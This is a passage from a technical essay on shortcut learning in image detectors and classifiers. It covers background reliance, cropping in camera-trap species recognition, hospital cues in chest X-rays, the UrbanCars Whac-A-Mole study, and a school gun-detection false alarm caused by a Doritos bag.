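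Another possible explanation is that the alteration reveals where the annotated box is. Blurring only the inside of a box leaves a rectangular edge exactly where the detector should predict the box, and using that edge is easier than recognising the object. Test images lack this edge, so accuracy falls. Varying the blurred area makes the edge a less reliable guide. Randomly shifting the borders of the altered regions would test this explanation.

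The method also improved AP50 by about 3% on Pascal VOC, which has no deliberate shift between training and test images, when only 10% to 20% of the training data was available. Part of its benefit in new weather may therefore come from better detection in general.

Zhou and Zare (2026), in *Beyond Task-Driven Features for Object Detection*, used information about the boxes to shape Faster R-CNN's features. They trained a separate network to give image patches similar representations if the objects had the same class and boxes of similar area and proportions. They then ran this network over each full image and used its output to highlight or suppress parts of the detector's feature map.

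On wildlife photographs, the best version raised mAP50 from 0.62 to 0.69 and recall from 0.76 to 0.83, while precision fell from 0.63 to 0.60. The gain in mAP50 is somewhat uncertain, because the lower score varied by 0.03 across five splits of the data and the higher one by 0.05. Zhou and Zare did not test the detector on altered backgrounds, so the only evidence that it relied less on the background is a few example images.

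Features that encode box size could also make a detector more dependent on how people drew the boxes. In the grape dataset, annotators chose to box mosaic virus more widely, and this method would organise the features partly by that choice. The method seems safer when annotators follow one drawing rule for every class.

All of these studies changed backgrounds, features or training images but not the annotation scope, so they don't show whether wider boxes would make a detector more dependent on context. The paprika photographs would be well suited to testing this because they have four sets of boxes. One could paste the diseased leaves onto new backgrounds and compare how many of them each of the four detectors still finds, ignoring the shape of the predicted boxes.

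### When context is good evidence

Removing all dependence on context would make some detectors worse. *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) describes context as crucial for recognising tiny objects, which may cover too few pixels to identify on their own. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review, reports that designs that use context get better results on small objects, in clutter and where one object hides another. Many of those results come from standard in-distribution tests, so they don't show how well these designs work when the surroundings change.

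Probability theory explains why context helps most with unclear objects. Let $F$ be the object's appearance and $B$ its background, and suppose that the background does not affect how a given object looks. Then the odds that the object is a car are

$$\frac{P(\text{car}\mid F,B)}{P(\text{not car}\mid F,B)}=\frac{P(F\mid\text{car})}{P(F\mid\text{not car})}\times\frac{P(\text{car}\mid B)}{P(\text{not car}\mid B)}$$

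Suppose cars make up half of the objects on roads but only 1 in 100 objects on lakes. If a car is twice as likely as any other object to produce a particular blurred shape, that shape has a 67% chance of being a car on a road and a 2% chance on a lake. In a sharp image, a car might be 1,000 times as likely to produce the shape, and the chance would be 99.9% on a road and 91% on a lake.

A detector that used context in this way would rely on the road to identify a distant, blurred car but would still report a clearly visible one in the water. The last factor also has to match the place where people use the detector. If cars are rarer on the roads there, or if boats often sit on trailers in car parks, the old odds will cause errors even though the calculation is correct.

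Which errors matter depends on what the detector is used for. Missing an occasional car in a river has little effect on a traffic count, since nearly all cars are on roads, but a system for detecting accidents needs to catch such unusual cases because finding them is its purpose. Kayhan and van Gemert likewise conclude that the best detector may depend on the role of context in the application.

Scoring clear and unclear objects separately would help distinguish useful context from a shortcut. If a detector uses context only to help with unclear objects, changing the background should affect recall for small or blurred objects much more than for large, sharp ones. Son and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they removed the road. In the ContextShift tests, however, new natural backgrounds affected objects of different sizes fairly evenly. The detectors were apparently relying on the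 background even for objects large enough to recognise without it.

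## Classifiers in deployed systems, and whether location labels protect them

Suppose that a recognition classifier is right 98% of the time when the background agrees with the class, and 40% of the time when it does not. If the two agree in a share $p$ of the images, its accuracy is

$$A(p)=0.98\,p+0.40\,(1-p)$$

With $p=0.95$, the classifier's accuracy is 95.1%. The same classifier is 69% accurate in a place where background and class agree in only half of the images.

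An in-distribution test gives developers almost no reason to choose a safer classifier. A classifier that is right 96% of the time when the background matches and 80% when it doesn't would score 95.2% on that test and 88% after the shift. It would beat the less safe classifier by only 0.1 points on the in-distribution test, but by 19 points after the shift. On 1,000 test images, chance typically moves a score near 95% by about 0.7 points, so the safer classifier could easily score lower on the in-distribution test.

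An obvious way to keep a classifier from relying on the background is to crop the image to its bounding box first. Camera traps are a good place to test this.

### Camera traps at new sites

Ecologists photograph animals with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Each camera records the same scene repeatedly, so if most of the animals it photographs are coyotes, a classifier trained on its images can use the rocks and bushes in the background as evidence for "coyote".

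Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured what happens when such a classifier meets a new scene. They used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 animal classes. The training images came from ten of the cameras and from even-numbered days. One test set had odd-day images from the same ten cameras, and the other had images from nine new ones. The table gives the share of animal images that the classifier got wrong:

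| Input | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Crop around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping roughly halved the error at new sites, but whether it made the classifier less dependent on the site is debatable. The gap in error between familiar and new sites shrank from 22.0 to 11.4 points, but the ratio of new-site error to familiar-site error grew from 2.2 to 2.4.

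Background is a useful cue at familiar sites, so removing it alone should have raised the error there. Cropping instead cut the error by more than half, probably because it also enlarges the animal. The network shrinks every input to 299 × 299 pixels, so an animal a tenth as wide as the photograph is about 30 pixels wide in the whole image and up to 299 in a crop. This enlargement presumably explains some of the improvement at new sites too. Shrinking each crop to 30 pixels and enlarging it again would separate the two effects, because it would remove the extra detail but keep the background out.

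Training on more photographs from the same sites helped little. When Beery and colleagues used all the training images from each site instead of a quarter of them, the crop classifier's accuracy at new sites rose from 80.6% to 83.4%. The two test sets had a similar mix of species, so that probably doesn't explain the gap in accuracy between them.

Other teams have found drops of a similar size. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites an experiment by Schneider and colleagues on Parks Canada images, in which the best of six networks was 95.6% accurate at its training locations and 68.7% at new ones.

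Detecting an animal seems to transfer to new sites better than classifying it. Beery and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN on their images, and its mAP50 fell only from 77.1 at familiar sites to 70.2 at new ones. The cameras take up to five frames per trigger, and when they scored only the most confident detection in each sequence, mAP50 was 84.8 at familiar sites and 84.1 at new ones.

### Finding the animal first

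These results suggest dividing the work between a detector and a classifier. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposed a general animal detector that works anywhere, followed by a classifier that each team trains on a smaller set of local images. This approach led to MegaDetector, which marks animals without naming the species. According to Fergus, it is now the standard first stage for reviewing camera-trap images.

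SpeciesNet is a current system of this kind. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes how it passes MegaDetector's crops to a classifier with more than 2,000 labels, filters the predictions by the country where the camera is, and falls back to a genus or family when confidence is low. The country filter also uses location as evidence, but through an explicit setting that users can change when they move the camera. They have no such setting to adjust if a classifier has learned to rely on the bushes on one hillside.

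In *To crop or not to crop*, Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) compared whole images with detector crops on a very large dataset. Adding the detector improved macro-averaged F1 by around 25%. This score averages F1 across species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

The pipeline also inherits the detector's mistakes. In the 2018 experiment, people had drawn the boxes, so every animal got a crop. *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat* (Norman, Bischoff and colleagues, 2022) used MegaDetector's boxes on images from Borneo, taken in habitats ranging from undisturbed forest to open ground. On habitats absent from training, mean F1 rose from 0.41 with whole images to 0.73 with crops. But the comparison left out some images in which MegaDetector had found nothing, often because only a leg or a tail was in view, and an ecologist using the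 pipeline would miss the animals in them.

Their overall F1 also rose, from 0.47 to 0.77, nearly the same gain as on unseen habitats. The larger view of the animal may therefore account for much of the benefit here as well.

*Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (Vyskočil and Picek, 2024) compares two ways of handling images in which the detector found nothing. Declaring them empty gave an overall accuracy of 49% to 50%, depending on the classifier. Passing the whole image to a second classifier gave 67% to 68%.

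However, that rescue brings the background back. The training recipe in *Bag of Tricks for Long-Tail Visual Recognition of Animal Species* (2022) likewise uses the whole image whenever no box has a confidence above 0.6. In these images the animal is small, hidden or half out of the frame, so relying on the scenery would improve a classifier's predictions most. A team could check for this by reporting accuracy at new sites separately for images with and without a crop.

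### How much background the crop keeps

A crop rarely contains only the animal. The *Bag of Tricks* recipe cuts a square around the detector's box, and Vyskočil and Picek also make their crops square, so that resizing does not distort the animal. A box twice as wide as it is high fills only half of the smallest square around it. Crops of long animals seen from the side therefore contain more background than crops of compact ones, and the amount of background can become a weak clue to the species.

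Some teams deliberately keep background in their crops. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) enlarged every MegaDetector box by 50% to preserve context. If the enlargement applies to both width and height, the original box fills about 44% of the crop.

All of these pipelines crop the photograph itself rather than the feature map, so the classifier can use only what is inside the crop. The detector that runs before it may still need familiar surroundings to find the animal.

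Vyskočil and Picek went one step further and removed the background inside the crop. They gave MegaDetector's boxes to Segment Anything and kept only the pixels in its outline of the animal. Then they trained three classifiers on each kind of input, using the same Southwestern images as the 2018 study. Each cell gives accuracy at familiar sites, then at new ones:

| Classifier | Whole image | Crop | Crop without background |
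|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 84.4 / 54.4 | 89.6 / 75.2 | 87.3 / 70.8 |
| BEiTV2 | 85.9 / 53.0 | 90.1 / 75.0 | 89.2 / 75.5 |
| EfficientViT-L3 | 83.5 / 60.4 | 87.2 / 76.9 | 85.5 / 74.2 |

Here cropping helped by 17 to 22 points at new sites and by 4 to 5 at familiar ones. It also removed a larger share of the errors at new sites (42% to 47%) than at familiar ones (22% to 33%). This is better evidence that the whole-image classifiers had relied on the background than the 2018 result is.

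Removing the rest of the background brought no further benefit. Accuracy at new sites fell for two classifiers and rose by half a point for the third. It was still 11 to 17 points lower at new sites than at familiar ones, although almost no background was left to cause the gap. Differences in lighting, camera type, viewing angle and the local mix of species may explain it. Segment Anything also failed on some infrared images and small animals, so bad outlines may have caused part of the loss.

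These figures have one serious weakness. They come from the validation images, and in Beery and colleagues' split, all the validation images from new sites come from a single camera. An unusual camera angle or a locally common species could greatly affect the result. Repeating the comparison on the nine test cameras would show how far it generalises.

### Current systems at new sites

Fergus tested recent detector-and-classifier systems, including DeepFaune, DeepFaune-UK and SpeciesNet, on about 20,000 British photographs from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project. DeepFaune is a European system, and Fergus made DeepFaune-UK by training DeepFaune's classifier further on 42,719 crops of British wildlife. DeepFaune-UK gave the exact answer for 88.8% of the images, compared with 56.5% for DeepFaune and 59.0% for SpeciesNet.

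Most of DeepFaune's deficit comes from its coarser labels. For example, it has one class for squirrels, while exact scoring requires "red squirrel" or "grey squirrel". When Fergus scored both systems with DeepFaune's labels, DeepFaune reached 91.4% and DeepFaune-UK stayed at 88.8%. The difference in naming rules had looked like a failure to generalise, and differences in the rules for drawing boxes can have the same effect when detectors are tested.

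The distinction between red and grey squirrels still matters to users. In Britain, red squirrels are protected and grey squirrels are invasive, and Fergus suggests that a classifier could control a feeder that opens only for greys. That classifier would have to identify the species, because the label "squirrel" covers both.

As in 2018, more training images did little to improve accuracy. Training on only 10% of the crops gave about the same accuracy on the MammalWeb photographs. A newer base model helped more, reducing the number of roe deer misclassified as fallow deer by 69%.

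The encouraging accuracies near 90% are averages over many sites. Jeon and colleagues separately tested 546 cameras with BioCLIP 2, which can identify more than 800,000 species without training on the site. They gave it a list of the species expected at each camera and enlarged crops from MegaDetector. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others, so cropping every image evidently had not made the sites equally easy.

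Training on a site's own photographs can make a classifier less accurate. Jeon and colleagues updated the model with everything a camera had recorded so far, then tested it on the following period, usually about a month. At the 20 cameras for which they list separate results, ordinary fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%, and no camera improved. A method that changes fewer of the model's parameters and compensates for rare species raised the average to 82.2%.

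They attribute the losses to having very few images of some species and to changes in both animals and backgrounds between periods. The background could be acting as a shortcut that fails when the scenery changes. If foxes appeared mostly in snow, a fine-tuned model might associate snow with foxes and do badly in spring. The enlarged crops leave plenty of snow in view. Running the same experiment with tight crops would show how much of the loss comes from the background and how much from the shortage of images.

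These systems also seem to perform worse for users than the best published scores suggest. An evaluation of camera-trap platforms on their users' own data, to which Fergus contributed, found generally low to moderate recall for individual species and concluded that most users would still have to review the predictions.

### Chest X-rays and hospitals

Classifiers can use the hospital as a shortcut in chest X-rays, just as they can use the camera site in other images. The pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals is one example, and Steinmann and colleagues mention dementia models that also relied on medically irrelevant features. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) cites COVID-19 models that performed significantly worse on images without cues such as hospital tags.

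A classifier can score fairly well by recognising which hospital an image came from, without detecting any sign of disease. A common measure for such classifiers is AUC, the probability that a random sick patient's image gets a higher score than a random healthy patient's, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose half the images come from hospital A, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, and half from hospital B, where 2% do. A classifier that recognises only the hospital gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low one.

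Of the sick patients, 93.75% are at A. Of the healthy ones, 41.7% are at A and 58.3% at B. The classifier ranks a pair correctly if the sick patient is at A and the healthy one at B, and it ties if both are at the same hospital:

$$\text{AUC}=0.9375\times0.583+\tfrac12\,(0.9375\times0.417+0.0625\times0.583)\approx0.76$$

The same classifier has an AUC of 0.5 within either hospital, so reporting each hospital's score separately would expose the shortcut without any new data. The shortcut would be harder to spot in a classifier that also had modest skill at reading X-rays, because its score within each hospital would look plausible and only the pooled score would be too high.

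A box around the lungs would help only if the cue lies outside it. Cropping to the box removes a token or tag near the edge of the film, but a tag on the patient's shoulder, for example, may fall inside the box. No crop or mask can remove differences in contrast, sharpness and noise between scanners, because they affect every pixel, including those in the lungs.

### Leaves on plain backgrounds

Plant disease classifiers face a similar shift when they move from the laboratory to the field. Xu and colleagues cite recent papers in which models trained on images with controlled backgrounds, such as a leaf on a sheet of paper, did worse on images with uncontrolled backgrounds. Testing on photographs taken in a field doesn't necessarily reveal this problem, because people sometimes move a leaf in front of something plain before photographing it.

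The drop in accuracy could have two causes. The classifier may have learned a shortcut because the background predicted the disease in training, for example if the photographer shot all the leaves with one disease on the same grey sheet. Or the background may have been uninformative, and the classifier failed without a shortcut because it never learned to ignore soil, stems and other leaves.

One can train a classifier on strips cut from the edges of the photographs, where there is no leaf. If it identifies the disease more often than chance, the background carries information about the label. This would not show that a classifier trained on whole photographs uses that information. To test whether it does, one could swap the backgrounds between diseases in the test images and count how many predictions change.

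A crop around the leaf still contains background. An oval leaf aligned with the sides of its box fills $\pi/4$, or 79%, of the box. If the leaf is three times as long as it is wide and lies at 45°, it fills only 47%, and the rest of the crop is paper. A mask or a crop of a single lesion would remove the paper.

Cropping an image to the lesion also removes the shape of the leaf. A classifier that receives only a brown spot may be unable to tell a grape leaf from a tomato leaf. This does not matter if a farmer uses it only on grapes, but in an app that accepts photographs of any plant, the classifier also needs the leaf's shape. How tightly to crop the image therefore depends on how people will use the classifier.

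### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Crops and masks act on cues outside the object. A classifier may use several shortcuts at once, and Li and colleagues tested what happens to the others when training suppresses one. They built a dataset, UrbanCars, in which every image shows a car in the centre, a background, and a second object on the right. The task is to decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck.

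In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, with alleys behind sedans and forest roads behind trucks. The second object also matches 95% of the time, such as a fire hydrant beside a sedan or a cow beside a truck. The two cues vary independently, so both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

The table gives accuracy in percent for several ways of training the same network. Li and colleagues report the first four columns either directly or as differences from the first. The last is the plain average over the four combinations of matching and mismatched cues, calculated from their figures:

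| Training method | In-distribution | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 | 74.1 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | 51.6 | 91.8 | 10.1 | 63.2 |
| DI, background labels | 94.7 | 96.9 | 67.7 | 69.5 | 82.5 |
| DI, object labels | 94.2 | 58.1 | 97.0 | 58.4 | 77.4 |
| DI, both kinds of label | 89.0 | 86.8 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 88.3 |
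| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 | 94.1 |

The standard classifier is a real example of the arithmetic at the start of this section. Its accuracy is 97.6% when the cues are as reliable as in training, 74.1% when each cue is right only half the time, and well below 50% when both cues point to the wrong class.

The DI method uses labels for the shortcut, here whether each background or second object is urban or rural. With background labels, the network became slightly more accurate on mismatched backgrounds than on its ordinary test, but its accuracy with a mismatched object fell from 86.4% to 67.7%. Labels for the second object had the reverse effect. Li and colleagues call this a Whac-A-Mole game because reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another.

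A method that strengthens a second shortcut can still be worth using, depending on which mismatches are common in the new setting. Both one-sided versions of DI raised the average over the four combinations, because the standard classifier fails so badly when both cues are misleading. CutMix, a general-purpose augmentation that pastes a patch of one training image into another, lowered the average.

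Several methods that try to find shortcuts without labels treat whatever the network learns first as the shortcut, so their results depend on when they are applied. After one pass through the training data, the standard network's answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of the validation images and with the second object in 60.6%. After the second pass, they agreed with each in around 71%. A method applied after the first pass therefore corrects mainly for the background, and one applied later can miss it.

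Li and colleagues propose the Last Layer Ensemble, which trains several final layers on one shared network, each on images with a different cue altered. Another small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new image resembles, and this estimate sets the weight of each final layer. The results are clearly the best in the table, but the method requires knowing the shortcuts in advance and being able to alter each one.

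They also studied ImageNet, where many training photographs of cardboard boxes carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to the test images, the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.1% to 49.4% over all classes, while its accuracy on cardboard boxes rose by 40 percentage points. Larger models trained on far more data were all affected too, but less.

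The ImageNet evidence for the Whac-A-Mole effect is weaker than the UrbanCars evidence. Training with altered backgrounds made the network less dependent on the background, but it also raised the watermark's boost to the cardboard-box class from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point increase amounts to three images. Across all classes, the watermark did slightly less damage after this training.

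The watermark runs across the middle of the photograph, so a box around the object would usually include it. In UrbanCars, by contrast, a tight crop around the car would remove most of the background and the second object, without anyone having to name either cue. Li and colleagues did not test crops, but boxes should protect a classifier best when the cues lie mostly outside the box, as they do here.

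Cropping may also create new cues. An animal 30 pixels wide produces a blurrier crop than one 300 pixels wide. If small species are usually blurry in the training crops, a classifier could use blur to recognise them, then fail when a better camera makes them sharp. Blurring some of the large animals during training would make that cue less reliable.

A box can also guide training without cropping. An attention penalty raises the loss when the classifier's activation map is strong outside the box. The network could still use the background around the box, because activations inside it have wide receptive fields that extend past its edges. The closest result so far is from Singh and colleagues, whose overlap penalty used no boxes and helped only a little. A fair test would compare an attention penalty with a simple crop, using the same boxes and the same new sites.

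### A false alarm at a school

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection system mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun and raised an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*, police approached with guns drawn and detained four teenagers, who have since sued the school district, the police department and Omnilert.

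The software was only part of what went wrong. According to the complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the alert had a confidence of 90%. Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the image and forwarded it. School and police officials recognised a bag of crisps and cancelled the alert within two minutes. More than ten minutes later, the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert to the school's police officer, who passed it on, and officers set out. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

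It is less clear why the system mistook the bag for a gun. The bag may simply have looked like one. Omnilert told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). Omnilert's staff forwarded the image, which gives this some support, although they were not neutral judges because they had just received a gun alert.

The student's posture may also have contributed. EssentiallySports' *Did an AI Weapons Detection System at a Baltimore County High School* (2026) reports, second-hand, that Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the system had interpreted a hand gesture as a potential threat. In a press release about another Maryland district, Omnilert describes its product as recognising both a gun and "the physical behavior consistent with gun violence". If posture counts towards an alert, the system is designed to use context.

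A shortcut is therefore a reasonable suspicion, but nobody has demonstrated one. None of these accounts describes a test of which features triggered the alert. Even a detector that learned only from the appearance of guns could mistake a crumpled, shiny bag for a gun in poor light.

The inspector general also found that 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County schools were false positives, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. That rate is alarming for anyone who has to act on the alerts, but it isn't evidence of a shortcut either. If a district's cameras supplied ten million images a day and the system wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise ten false alerts a day, and almost every alert would be false because guns at schools are so rare. Omnilert also told TMZ that the system flags anything that could be a firearm so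 that trained staff can review it, according to *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). A system set up that way accepts many false alarms to miss fewer guns.

An experiment could show whether posture triggers the alerts. An actor would stand in front of the same camera and hold a replica gun, a bag of crisps, a phone or nothing, first in a shooting grip and then in a relaxed one. If the phone triggered alerts only in the shooting grip, the system would be relying on the hand. If the bag triggered alerts in both grips, and also when it lay on a table, the problem would be the bag's appearance.
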